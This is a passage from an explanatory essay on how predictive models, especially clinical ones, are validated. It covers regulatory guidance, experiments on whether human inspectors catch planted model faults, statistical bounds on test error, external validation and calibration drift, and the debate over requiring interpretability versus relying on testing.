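Bank supervisors in the United States have asked since at least 2011 for both checks that a model makes sense and tests of its predictions. That year the Federal Reserve (in SR 11-7) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued parallel guidance that divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis (OCC, 2011). Evaluating conceptual soundness means checking whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the model's purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what happened.

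The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the earlier version for the banks that the OCC supervises. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts but is more flexible about the first. The agencies write that examining a model's theory may be important for some models, while measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. A bank could thus support the conceptual soundness of a complex model without anyone following its calculation. But a comparison can miss errors, since two models trained on the same flawed records will tend to agree.

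The new text is advice, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get a model changed. These experts are well placed to ask how many earlier versions failed. The agencies also warn that an accurate and well-designed model can be risky if people use it for the wrong purpose, as the pneumonia team might have done. Where a model depends heavily on expert judgement, they recommend outcomes analysis to test how good that judgement was.

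## Whether people who inspect a model find its faults

The value of a sense check depends on how often inspectors approve unsound models. Researchers can measure this by giving people a model with a known fault. In most such experiments, though, participants decide a single case with the model's advice on the screen, rather than reviewing the model before anyone uses it.

### What the experiments measure

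Some researchers ask participants how much they like, understand or trust a model. Others measure how often participants follow its advice when it is right, or how often they correct it when it is wrong. An explanation can improve any of these results without improving the others.

If the advice is right in a share q of cases, then

share of right decisions = q × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong advice corrected)

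Suppose a hospital's model is right for 95 patients in 100. With a new screen, doctors follow right advice 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, but correct wrong advice only 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. Right decisions rise from 78.5 to 86.5 per cent. But the doctors now miss 4 of the model's 5 mistakes, up from 2.5, so the new screen makes them worse at finding faults.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants received only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Such a study can show that explanations make people follow good advice more often, but not that they help people reject bad advice. Opinion surveys show even less. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a type of heatmap as understandable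 and trustworthy, but they might have rated a heatmap for a bad model the same way.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested all three outcomes in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants, recruited online in the United States, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used all eight facts, and for others it used only size and number of bathrooms. Only half of each group saw the model's coefficients. The two models gave the same prices, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model looked.

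In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. One group worked without a model. For each new apartment, the others guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing the price the model would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even though they could in principle have calculated it exactly. The average error differed by as much as $129,000 between groups, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. These people couldn't simulate an eight-feature linear model well in the time they were willing to give it, although such a model may be readable on paper.

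Being able to guess what price the model would predict didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients said they were more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model were in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The average error in people's estimates differed between the groups with a model by at most $16,000, or about 1 per cent of the average price. All of these groups did better than people without a model and worse than the model itself.

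To test whether people could catch a mistake, the researchers used the model's coefficient of $350,000 for each bathroom. They invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1.5 million. People who saw the model's two coefficients estimated its price at $1.48 million on average, while people who couldn't see them gave estimates further from the model's. The invented apartment had no true price, but the result was similar for a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model overpriced it, and people who could see the coefficients made larger errors than people who couldn't.

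The researchers had expected the opposite. They repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same, except that participants were no more confident in the readable model this time.

In another version, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

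weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Again, people did not follow the readable model more closely when it was right. But this time, seeing the coefficients did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

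The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that pricing it beforehand had made them look at it properly. They tested this on 800 people using only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and there was no significant difference between them.

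The harm from visible coefficients was modest. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the two later experiments that included it. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the coefficients would give an estimate closer to the model's bad price than a randomly chosen person who did not roughly 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The distraction theory fits the results, but the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about.

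Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues stress that they studied only laypeople, one kind of model and one subject. Their sessions were also short. They add that the negative coefficient for total rooms in the eight-feature model may have put people off. Like the second kidney test's coefficient, it was negative because of correlated features. A real estate agent might have done better with both models. Still, the experiments are good evidence that showing people a coefficient doesn't ensure they will notice the fault it causes.

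### Data scientists looking for planted faults

Professionals who build models should be better at inspecting them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed eleven such professionals at a large technology company as they examined models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six examined an additive model of the kind that Caruana, one of the paper's co-authors, had used for pneumonia. The other five examined a more complex boosted-tree model using SHAP, a popular feature-attribution tool.

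The researchers had tampered with the data in four ways, and asked a question about each affected feature:

| Planted fault | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice under different names | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of government employee listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

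Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a fault, yet participants noticed faults only 11 times out of a possible 44. If inspectors miss such faults three times in four, their approval raises the odds that a model is free of one by a factor of at most 1.33. Participants did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it.

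The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot, the kind of oddity a readable model should reveal. One participant who used the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools for being public and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and others with machine learning experience. Participants given the additive model read its plots more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those given SHAP read theirs. For about half the participants, the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the additive model made them more sceptical than SHAP did. But they were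 no less willing to deploy the model, and few in any group mentioned a suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

The participants had some reason to be willing to deploy the model, since both models were right on about 90 per cent of the test data and the scrambling affected only the explanations. One participant explicitly relied on the performance figures. But many used the plots to tell a plausible story about the model instead of looking for problems. A participant who saw scrambled plots decided that they made "actual sense" because a married, college-educated person would probably earn more.

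A 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues also found no evidence that SHAP helped users tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

### Clinicians with a biased adviser

Clinicians know more about their patients than data scientists know about strangers' incomes, so they might more easily recognise when a model's reasons are bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

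Each clinician first assessed two patients without help, then six with advice from a model. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

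Without advice, clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their judgements. The advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The loss came mainly from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the bad explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

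With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The result is therefore compatible with heatmaps preventing more than half of the harm, but it isn't good evidence that they prevent that much. The study was also a web survey, and clinicians might take more care when they see patients in person.

A heatmap helps less than a readable model. It can show that a model used the bones in an X-ray, but the clinician has to work out that the model treats bone density as a sign of age. With a readable model, she would see "add 30 points if the patient is 80 or over". Most clinicians would probably find that rule odd, but the study did not test whether they would stop following the model's advice.

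### Newer experiments

The newer evidence mostly agrees with these results, with one exception. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

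Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined right and wrong advice separately. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Adding an explanation, either a heatmap or a written argument, left accuracy at 49 per cent but made people more confident.

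In two larger studies, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60 per cent of them. One study used visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Different groups saw the answer alone or with extra information. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Task and support | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Right answers |
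|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with the AI's probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 |
| Puzzles, with a written explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Logic questions, with a written explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

For the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. For the logic questions, the written explanations led people to follow more of the right advice and correct more of the wrong advice. The group given these explanations was the only one to do better than the AI alone, but it still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

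A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself and see whether it skips a condition. But the explanation was a language model's argument for the answer, not an account of the calculation that produced it. The result supports giving people reasons they can check, which a readable model may or may not provide. A doctor can verify that the toy hospital score added 3 points for fast breathing, but she can't tell from the patient's notes whether 3 was the right number.

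Other work suggests that the type of explanation and the user's expertise also matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. It also cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too much on AI, because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct.

### Inspectors with more time

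Defenders of readable models can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. A doctor on a busy ward has only a minute or two to consider one patient, while an auditor can spend a week on the whole model, find out how the data were produced, run the model on unusual cases and ask a specialist about anything odd. If the auditor removes a fault before the hospital uses the model, it matters less whether the doctor would have noticed it.

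Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew from reading the model's coefficients that it would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they used this to design their test. The participants could see the same bathroom coefficient but mostly failed to use it. Like the researchers, the doctors who explained the asthma rule had time to think about it, at a meeting about the model rather than while treating a patient.

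Researchers have also found faults by examining more complex models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large database, without anyone first selecting the features. Researchers examining it found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. This predictor works only as long as priests keep visiting on the same occasions, so the model would predict less well at a hospital with a different chaplaincy.

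These cases don't show how often careful inspection succeeds, because people publish the faults they find and nobody can list the ones that inspectors missed. Measuring a success rate requires planting faults, as in the study of eleven data scientists, who missed most of them despite professional training and suitable tools. However, few knew the dataset well and none had a week to inspect the model, so a specialist auditor might do much better. In the larger survey, the more experienced data scientists were less ready to deploy a model with nonsensical explanations.

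Results are more encouraging in experiments where people can correct a model as well as inspect it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people debug a model better when they understand it. In that experiment, ordinary users of a text classifier corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently when they could see and adjust the reasons for its predictions. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing additive models by hand. Its developers gave seven data scientists an eight-minute tutorial, then asked them to look for surprising patterns in a model of loan repayments and edit its curves. The study tested whether the tool was usable and useful, not whether the edits improved the model's predictions.

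An auditor with a week could also learn a lot about a black box, for instance by having it price thousands of made-up apartments and sorting them by price per square foot. An experiment to test whether readability explains the auditor's success would have to give two teams the same time and the same freedom to run the model, but show the formula to only one. Few such experiments exist outside some recent work with teams auditing language models.

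Examples of a model's mistakes may help inspectors too. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 40 participants used SHAP or a similar tool to predict how a model would behave. Their scores rose significantly after they saw cases the model had misclassified and the input changes that would have altered its output. Some complained that this information confused them, but it seems to have helped them recognise misclassifications.

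## What testing a model on new data establishes

In the experiments with planted faults, people who inspected a model usually missed the fault. A test on new cases doesn't rely on anyone noticing it. If a fault causes wrong predictions for the test patients, those predictions count as errors even if no one can explain them.

### A bound that holds for any model

Suppose a model predicts which patients will die, and its developers have stopped changing it. It then has a true error rate, meaning the share of all patients in the population for whom its prediction would be wrong. To estimate this rate, the hospital draws n patients at random and writes down 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Each entry is like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up 1 with a probability equal to the true error rate. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the share of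 ones in such a series rarely falls far from that probability:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Let δ be the risk of a misleading result that the hospital will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within

√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

of the true error. For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model was wrong about 5 per cent of those patients, the hospital can be fairly confident that its true error rate is below 6.4 per cent.

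The margin depends only on n and δ, so it is the same for a list of three rules and a network with a billion weights. The proof here uses only whether each prediction for a new patient was right. Rudin and Carlson's bound favoured short rule lists only because it started from the error on the training data.

The formula is conservative because it has to cover models that are wrong half of the time. For a model with an error rate near 5 per cent, the usual 95 per cent interval from 10,000 patients extends only about 0.4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many patients.

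The hospital may also test many models and keep the best, whose result is then probably due in part to luck. If 100 models made their predictions by coin toss, the best of them would typically be right about 54 per cent of the time on 1,000 patients. To allow for this, the hospital can divide δ by the number of models, which keeps the chance of a misleading result for any of them to at most δ. With 100 models and 10,000 patients, the margin becomes √(8.29 / 20,000), or about 2.0 points. The increase is small because the margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

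### Perfect results and small groups

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n patients right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 patients this bound is about 0.3 per cent, which would satisfy most hospitals. But if only 20 of them have a rare blood disorder, the bound for that group is about 14 per cent. The model could be wrong about one in seven such patients in general and still make no errors on the 20 tested. The overall result doesn't rule this out, because an error rate of 14 per cent in 2 per cent of patients adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the total.

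To lower the bound for the rare disorder to 1 per cent, the hospital would need about 300 patients with the disorder, and the model would have to be right about all of them. Because such patients make up 2 per cent of arrivals, the hospital would have to test about 15,000 people or seek out patients with the disorder.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the developers made no use of the test data. In practice they often look at the result, adjust the model and test it again on the same patients. If they chose 100 models before seeing any results, dividing δ by 100 keeps the bound valid for all of them. If they design each version in response to the last result, the bound has to cover every version they might have built, and nobody can list those. Their final figure will then tend to make the model look more accurate than it is, much as revising a model until doctors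 approve of it makes their approval worthless. The hospital can avoid this by testing the final version on new patients.

The recorded outcomes also have to be right. Death is fairly easy to record, but many models predict diagnoses, and experts disagree about those. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study in which seven expert radiologists checked the same 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52 of them. One radiologist dissented on 24, two on 13 and three on 11, which makes 83 dissenting labels out of 700. If the majority was always right, a single radiologist's labels were wrong about 12 per cent of the time on average. A perfect model tested against such labels would appear to have an error rate of about 12 per cent, and a model that had learned the labelling radiologist's habits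 might appear more accurate.

Finally, the test patients must be independent random draws from the population on which the hospital will use the model. Ten thousand patients from one hospital are a large sample of its patients, but they represent only one hospital, so Hoeffding's formula gives no useful margin of error for another hospital, however many patients the first one adds.

### Testing beyond the original hospital

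Medical researchers call a test on patients from the original population internal validation. EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *OASIS +*. OASIS is a readable score for intensive care that adds up points for ten measurements, such as heart rate and urine output. The team trained 200 decision trees on the same ten measurements, using a random 70 per cent of the records of 31,884 patients from one Boston hospital, and tested them on the other 9,566. The trees predicted deaths better than OASIS and eight other established scores.

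Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for the overall error rate on 9,566 patients. Only 1,006 of them died, so the margin for the share of deaths that the model correctly predicts is about 4.3 points. Both margins apply to patients at this hospital between 2001 and 2012. The comparison also favored the trees, because they learned from the same hospital's records, while other researchers had developed the older scores on other data.

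External validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place or time. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) calls a model reproducible if it works on a new sample from the same population, and transportable if it works on one from a different but related population. A model may be transportable in some respects but not others. For example, it may work in other countries but fail on patients with milder disease or when doctors measure the features differently.

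Models usually do worse in external tests. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart and vascular disease. It used the ranking measure that Lin and colleagues applied to reoffenders, which doctors call the c-statistic, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The median was 0.76 on the data used to build the models and 0.64 on new data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike than the original ones. The toy hospital score would show the same effect in a retirement home where everyone is over 80. Age would separate those patients less well, even if the score treats age correctly.

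A model that ranks patients well can still give the wrong risks. Halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking, but a patient with a 40 per cent chance of dying would appear to have a 20 per cent chance. Researchers therefore also check calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent, about 40 in 100 should have the outcome.

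Calibration varies a lot from place to place. Researchers tested one model of deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients covering 16 countries. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. From the spread of the results, they calculated what to expect in a new group of patients, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Measure | Ideal | Average | Expected range in a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
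| c-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Deaths per 100 predicted | 100 | 65 | 23 to 189 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At 0.5, the predicted log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be. Leaving aside the average overestimate, a predicted risk of 90 per cent would mean a true risk of 75 per cent, and a predicted risk of 10 per cent would mean a true risk of 25 per cent. A hospital that wants to adopt this model can expect it to rank patients fairly well, but has little idea whether it will predict too many deaths or too few.

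Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop calling any model "validated", because patients differ between hospitals, measurements differ between the people who make them, and both change over time. For example, when 40 clinicians examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients each clinician recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20 per cent. A later survey found that clinicians with high figures had asked about hormonal therapy more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

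Better measurement can make a model's predictions worse. If the developers had only rough blood pressure readings, training would give blood pressure a small coefficient, because a rough reading is weak evidence. At a hospital with careful readings, the model would then give blood pressure too little weight.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the death rate over time. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die, and 4.1 per cent did. Ten years later it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline over the period, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

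Interpretable models can also become less accurate over time. In a study of kidney injury at American veterans' hospitals, researchers built models from admissions in 2003 and followed their predictions until 2012. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated the risk. The logistic regression formula was the same in 2012 as in 2003, so a doctor could not have told from reading it that its risk estimates had become too high.

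*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, an article for medical researchers, warns that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues even question journals that demand one external validation with every new model, since researchers may then report whichever test came out well. They want more tests in more places, each with at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. They recommend that a hospital run its own test before using a model, then monitor the model and update it when the risks drift. Good results in dozens of hospitals would not guarantee success in the next one, but they would allow that hospital to estimate how much worse than average its own results might be, as the table does for COVID-19.

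### From good predictions to better care

Whether a model improves decisions depends on what doctors do at a given risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of recommending a biopsy when a man's risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10 per cent. Someone who chooses this threshold is treating one missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. Decision curve analysis uses the implied exchange rate to calculate a net benefit:

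net benefit = cancers found − unnecessary biopsies × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 men, of whom 100 have the cancer:

| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everybody | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Use a well-calibrated model | 85 | 300 | 52 |
| Use the same model with inflated risks | 95 | 700 | 17 |

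Both versions of the model rank the men identically, but the version with inflated risks provides only a third of the benefit. An analyst would repeat the calculation for other thresholds, since some men fear a missed cancer more than others do. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, a review of models for a lung disease of premature babies, suggests using this analysis to screen models before funding studies of their effects on patients.

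These calculations use old records. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients as they arrive but hides the output from the staff. This shows whether the model's inputs are available in time. A silent trial would have exposed the leak in the pneumonia records at once, because second-day readings don't exist when the patient arrives. It is also the last chance to compare the predictions with outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. But it would not have exposed the danger to asthmatics, because doctors would have kept sending them to intensive care and their outcomes would have continued to match the low predicted risk.

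A hospital needs a randomised impact study to find out whether patients do better when doctors use a model, which is the question Hatherley and colleagues raised. The study randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model. Its results reflect the effects of good predictions, and also of doctors ignoring the model's advice or trusting it when they shouldn't.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a neural network that nobody can interpret in breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. In 2025 Hernström, Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0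 without it, and that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent of women.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. The team therefore also counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. In January 2026 they reported in *The Lancet* a rate of 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software may have reduced these cancers by about a third or increased them by up to 18 per cent. This result met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. It is strong evidence for this software, used in this way in Sweden. It doesn't yet show whether fewer women die, and it is little evidence of how the same network would perform without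 a radiologist.

A randomised trial could also have revealed the danger to asthmatics. To have a good chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example, between death rates of 6 and 20 per cent, it would need about 90 asthmatics in each group. If one pneumonia patient in 20 has asthma, the trial would have to enrol about 3,600 patients, and the investigators would have to think of reporting the asthmatics separately. About a dozen asthmatics would die because the model had sent them home. The researchers who read the rule learned of the danger without any deaths, which is a good reason to look for faults before a trial as well as during it.

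Most claims that a medical model "works" rest on the early kinds of test, because few models go through the later ones. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review, found seven models that predict the outcomes of peritonitis, an abdominal infection, in dialysis patients. By the strictest definition, only one had undergone external validation. Nobody had tested any of them on patients followed forward in time or studied their effects on care.

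### The case for relying on tests

The argument that testing is enough goes roughly like this:

1. Patients benefit from a prediction if it is accurate enough to improve a decision.
2. Well-designed tests measure accuracy, and randomised trials measure the benefit, without anyone knowing how the prediction came about.
3. Medicine already accepts drugs on this kind of evidence.
4. Hospitals should therefore accept a well-tested model on the same evidence, and should not also demand that somebody can read it.

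Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, although how it works is still uncertain. Alex John London used both examples in his 2019 "lethal prejudice" essay. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward use of black boxes, but treats such examples as the best objection to its position.

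London also thinks that medical theories are often less reliable than the trials that test them, and that doctors have harmed patients by trusting theories too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol. They developed lung cancer and died more often than the control group, and the organisers stopped the trial early. An expert who judged models by such theories would reject some good ones and approve some bad ones.

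He also thinks the asthma rule shows the need to test a model for the decision at hand, not, as is usually argued, the need to read the model. He argues that regulators should allow each model only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He asks for tests on several datasets, trials against standard care and continuing audits. These requirements go far beyond a good result on a random split, and they would have ruled out using the pneumonia model to send patients home.

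Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. People rely on their eyesight in this way without knowing any optics. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the idea to medical software and call it computational reliabilism. For example, they argue that when a black box calculates a dose of chemotherapy, medical staff are justified in believing the dose is right if the system is reliable.

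The difficulty is to establish that it is reliable, and for this Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts in the field have judged the system.

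The last indicator relies on the sense check again, so it has all the same weaknesses. Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency to the list. They say at one point that their account doesn't require transparency, and at another that it is necessary but not sufficient, so they support black boxes less firmly than their title suggests.

Reliability is also relative to a group of patients. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. A doctor in Copenhagen who cited the New York record would hold a belief produced by a process that was reliable somewhere else. Reliabilism thus doesn't specify which population to use, and a trust contract like Shen's has to specify it.

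Durán and Jongsma stress that even a justified belief in a prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. Understanding how the model made its prediction wouldn't resolve their disagreement either.

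*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), a paper from Utrecht, comes closest to stating the case for testing directly. It argues that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions that doctors and patients make together. It objects to explanations because people can hardly avoid reading them causally. A doctor may then trust a model because the explanation matches her beliefs, or dismiss a good model because the explanation doesn't. People also make both mistakes when they check whether a readable model makes sense.

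### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Critics object that a drug stays the same while software changes. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, distinguishes locked systems, which keep the same algorithm after approval, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data. The objection is sound for adaptive systems, because Hoeffding's bound applies to a fixed model, and after each update the old test result describes a model that the hospital no longer uses. But hospitals and regulators can require locked models, or a new test with every update. Stier replies that even a locked system may draw on new sources of data. He admits that the hospital could keep its data sources fixed too, but thinks errors would still be hard to detect.

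A better version of the objection is that results from drug trials often carry over to ordinary care, whereas a model may fail in another hospital in the same city. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, presents this reply alongside London's argument. A plausible reason for the difference is that aspirin acts on chemistry that is much the same in every patient, while a model relies on records, whose meaning depends on who ordered the test, which machine performed it and what the staff wrote down. The wide ranges for the COVID-19 model support this objection, so one trial of a model should count for less than one trial of a drug.

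The calibration of readable models drifts too, so drift is a reason to test models in more places and repeat the tests, not a reason to prefer readable models as such. Reading a model can help a hospital decide which patients to check first, such as the dialysis patients in the readmission model.

Another objection is that before a drug reaches a large trial, chemists and biologists have usually given reasons to think that it might work. According to London, about half of the drugs that enter the final phase of trials still fail. If half of them work, a trial detects 80 per cent of those that do, and 5 per cent of the useless ones pass by luck, then 94 per cent of the drugs that pass work. If researchers instead tried substances at random and only 1 in 100 worked, only 14 per cent of those that passed would work. The same trial result therefore gives much less reason to think that a drug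 works when there was little reason to expect success.

Prior knowledge matters most when the test is small and its result is a simple pass or fail. A test of a model on 10,000 patients measures the error rate to within about a percentage point, and no reasonable prior opinion would change that estimate much for patients of the same kind. For other patients, knowledge of how the model and the disease work matters more, because there are no data to outweigh it. Such knowledge can also suggest which side effects to look for, though it doesn't always. Studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, only in the early 1980s. Neither decades of successful use nor Vane's discovery of how aspirin works had revealed the danger.

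*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* prefers a comparison with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because they need to know how the machines can go wrong. Durán and Jongsma draw the opposite lesson from scanners, which doctors take responsibility for using even though they can't fully explain them. Both observations are correct. An operator can learn from tests and training that metal implants distort an image, without being able to derive this from physics. Doctors who use a black box likewise need a list of its known failures, which the hospital has to compile through testing.

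The hardest objection is that validation measures average performance and offers no guarantee for "this patient, now". Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) raise it in *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine. They describe a black box that gives a patient who looks well a 73 per cent chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The model may have picked up early signs that the doctor can't see, or it may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as a medication list that resembles those of septic patients. Stier makes the related point that a hospital can know that a system has succeeded in a population, but can't know this of a patient whom the system has never advised on.

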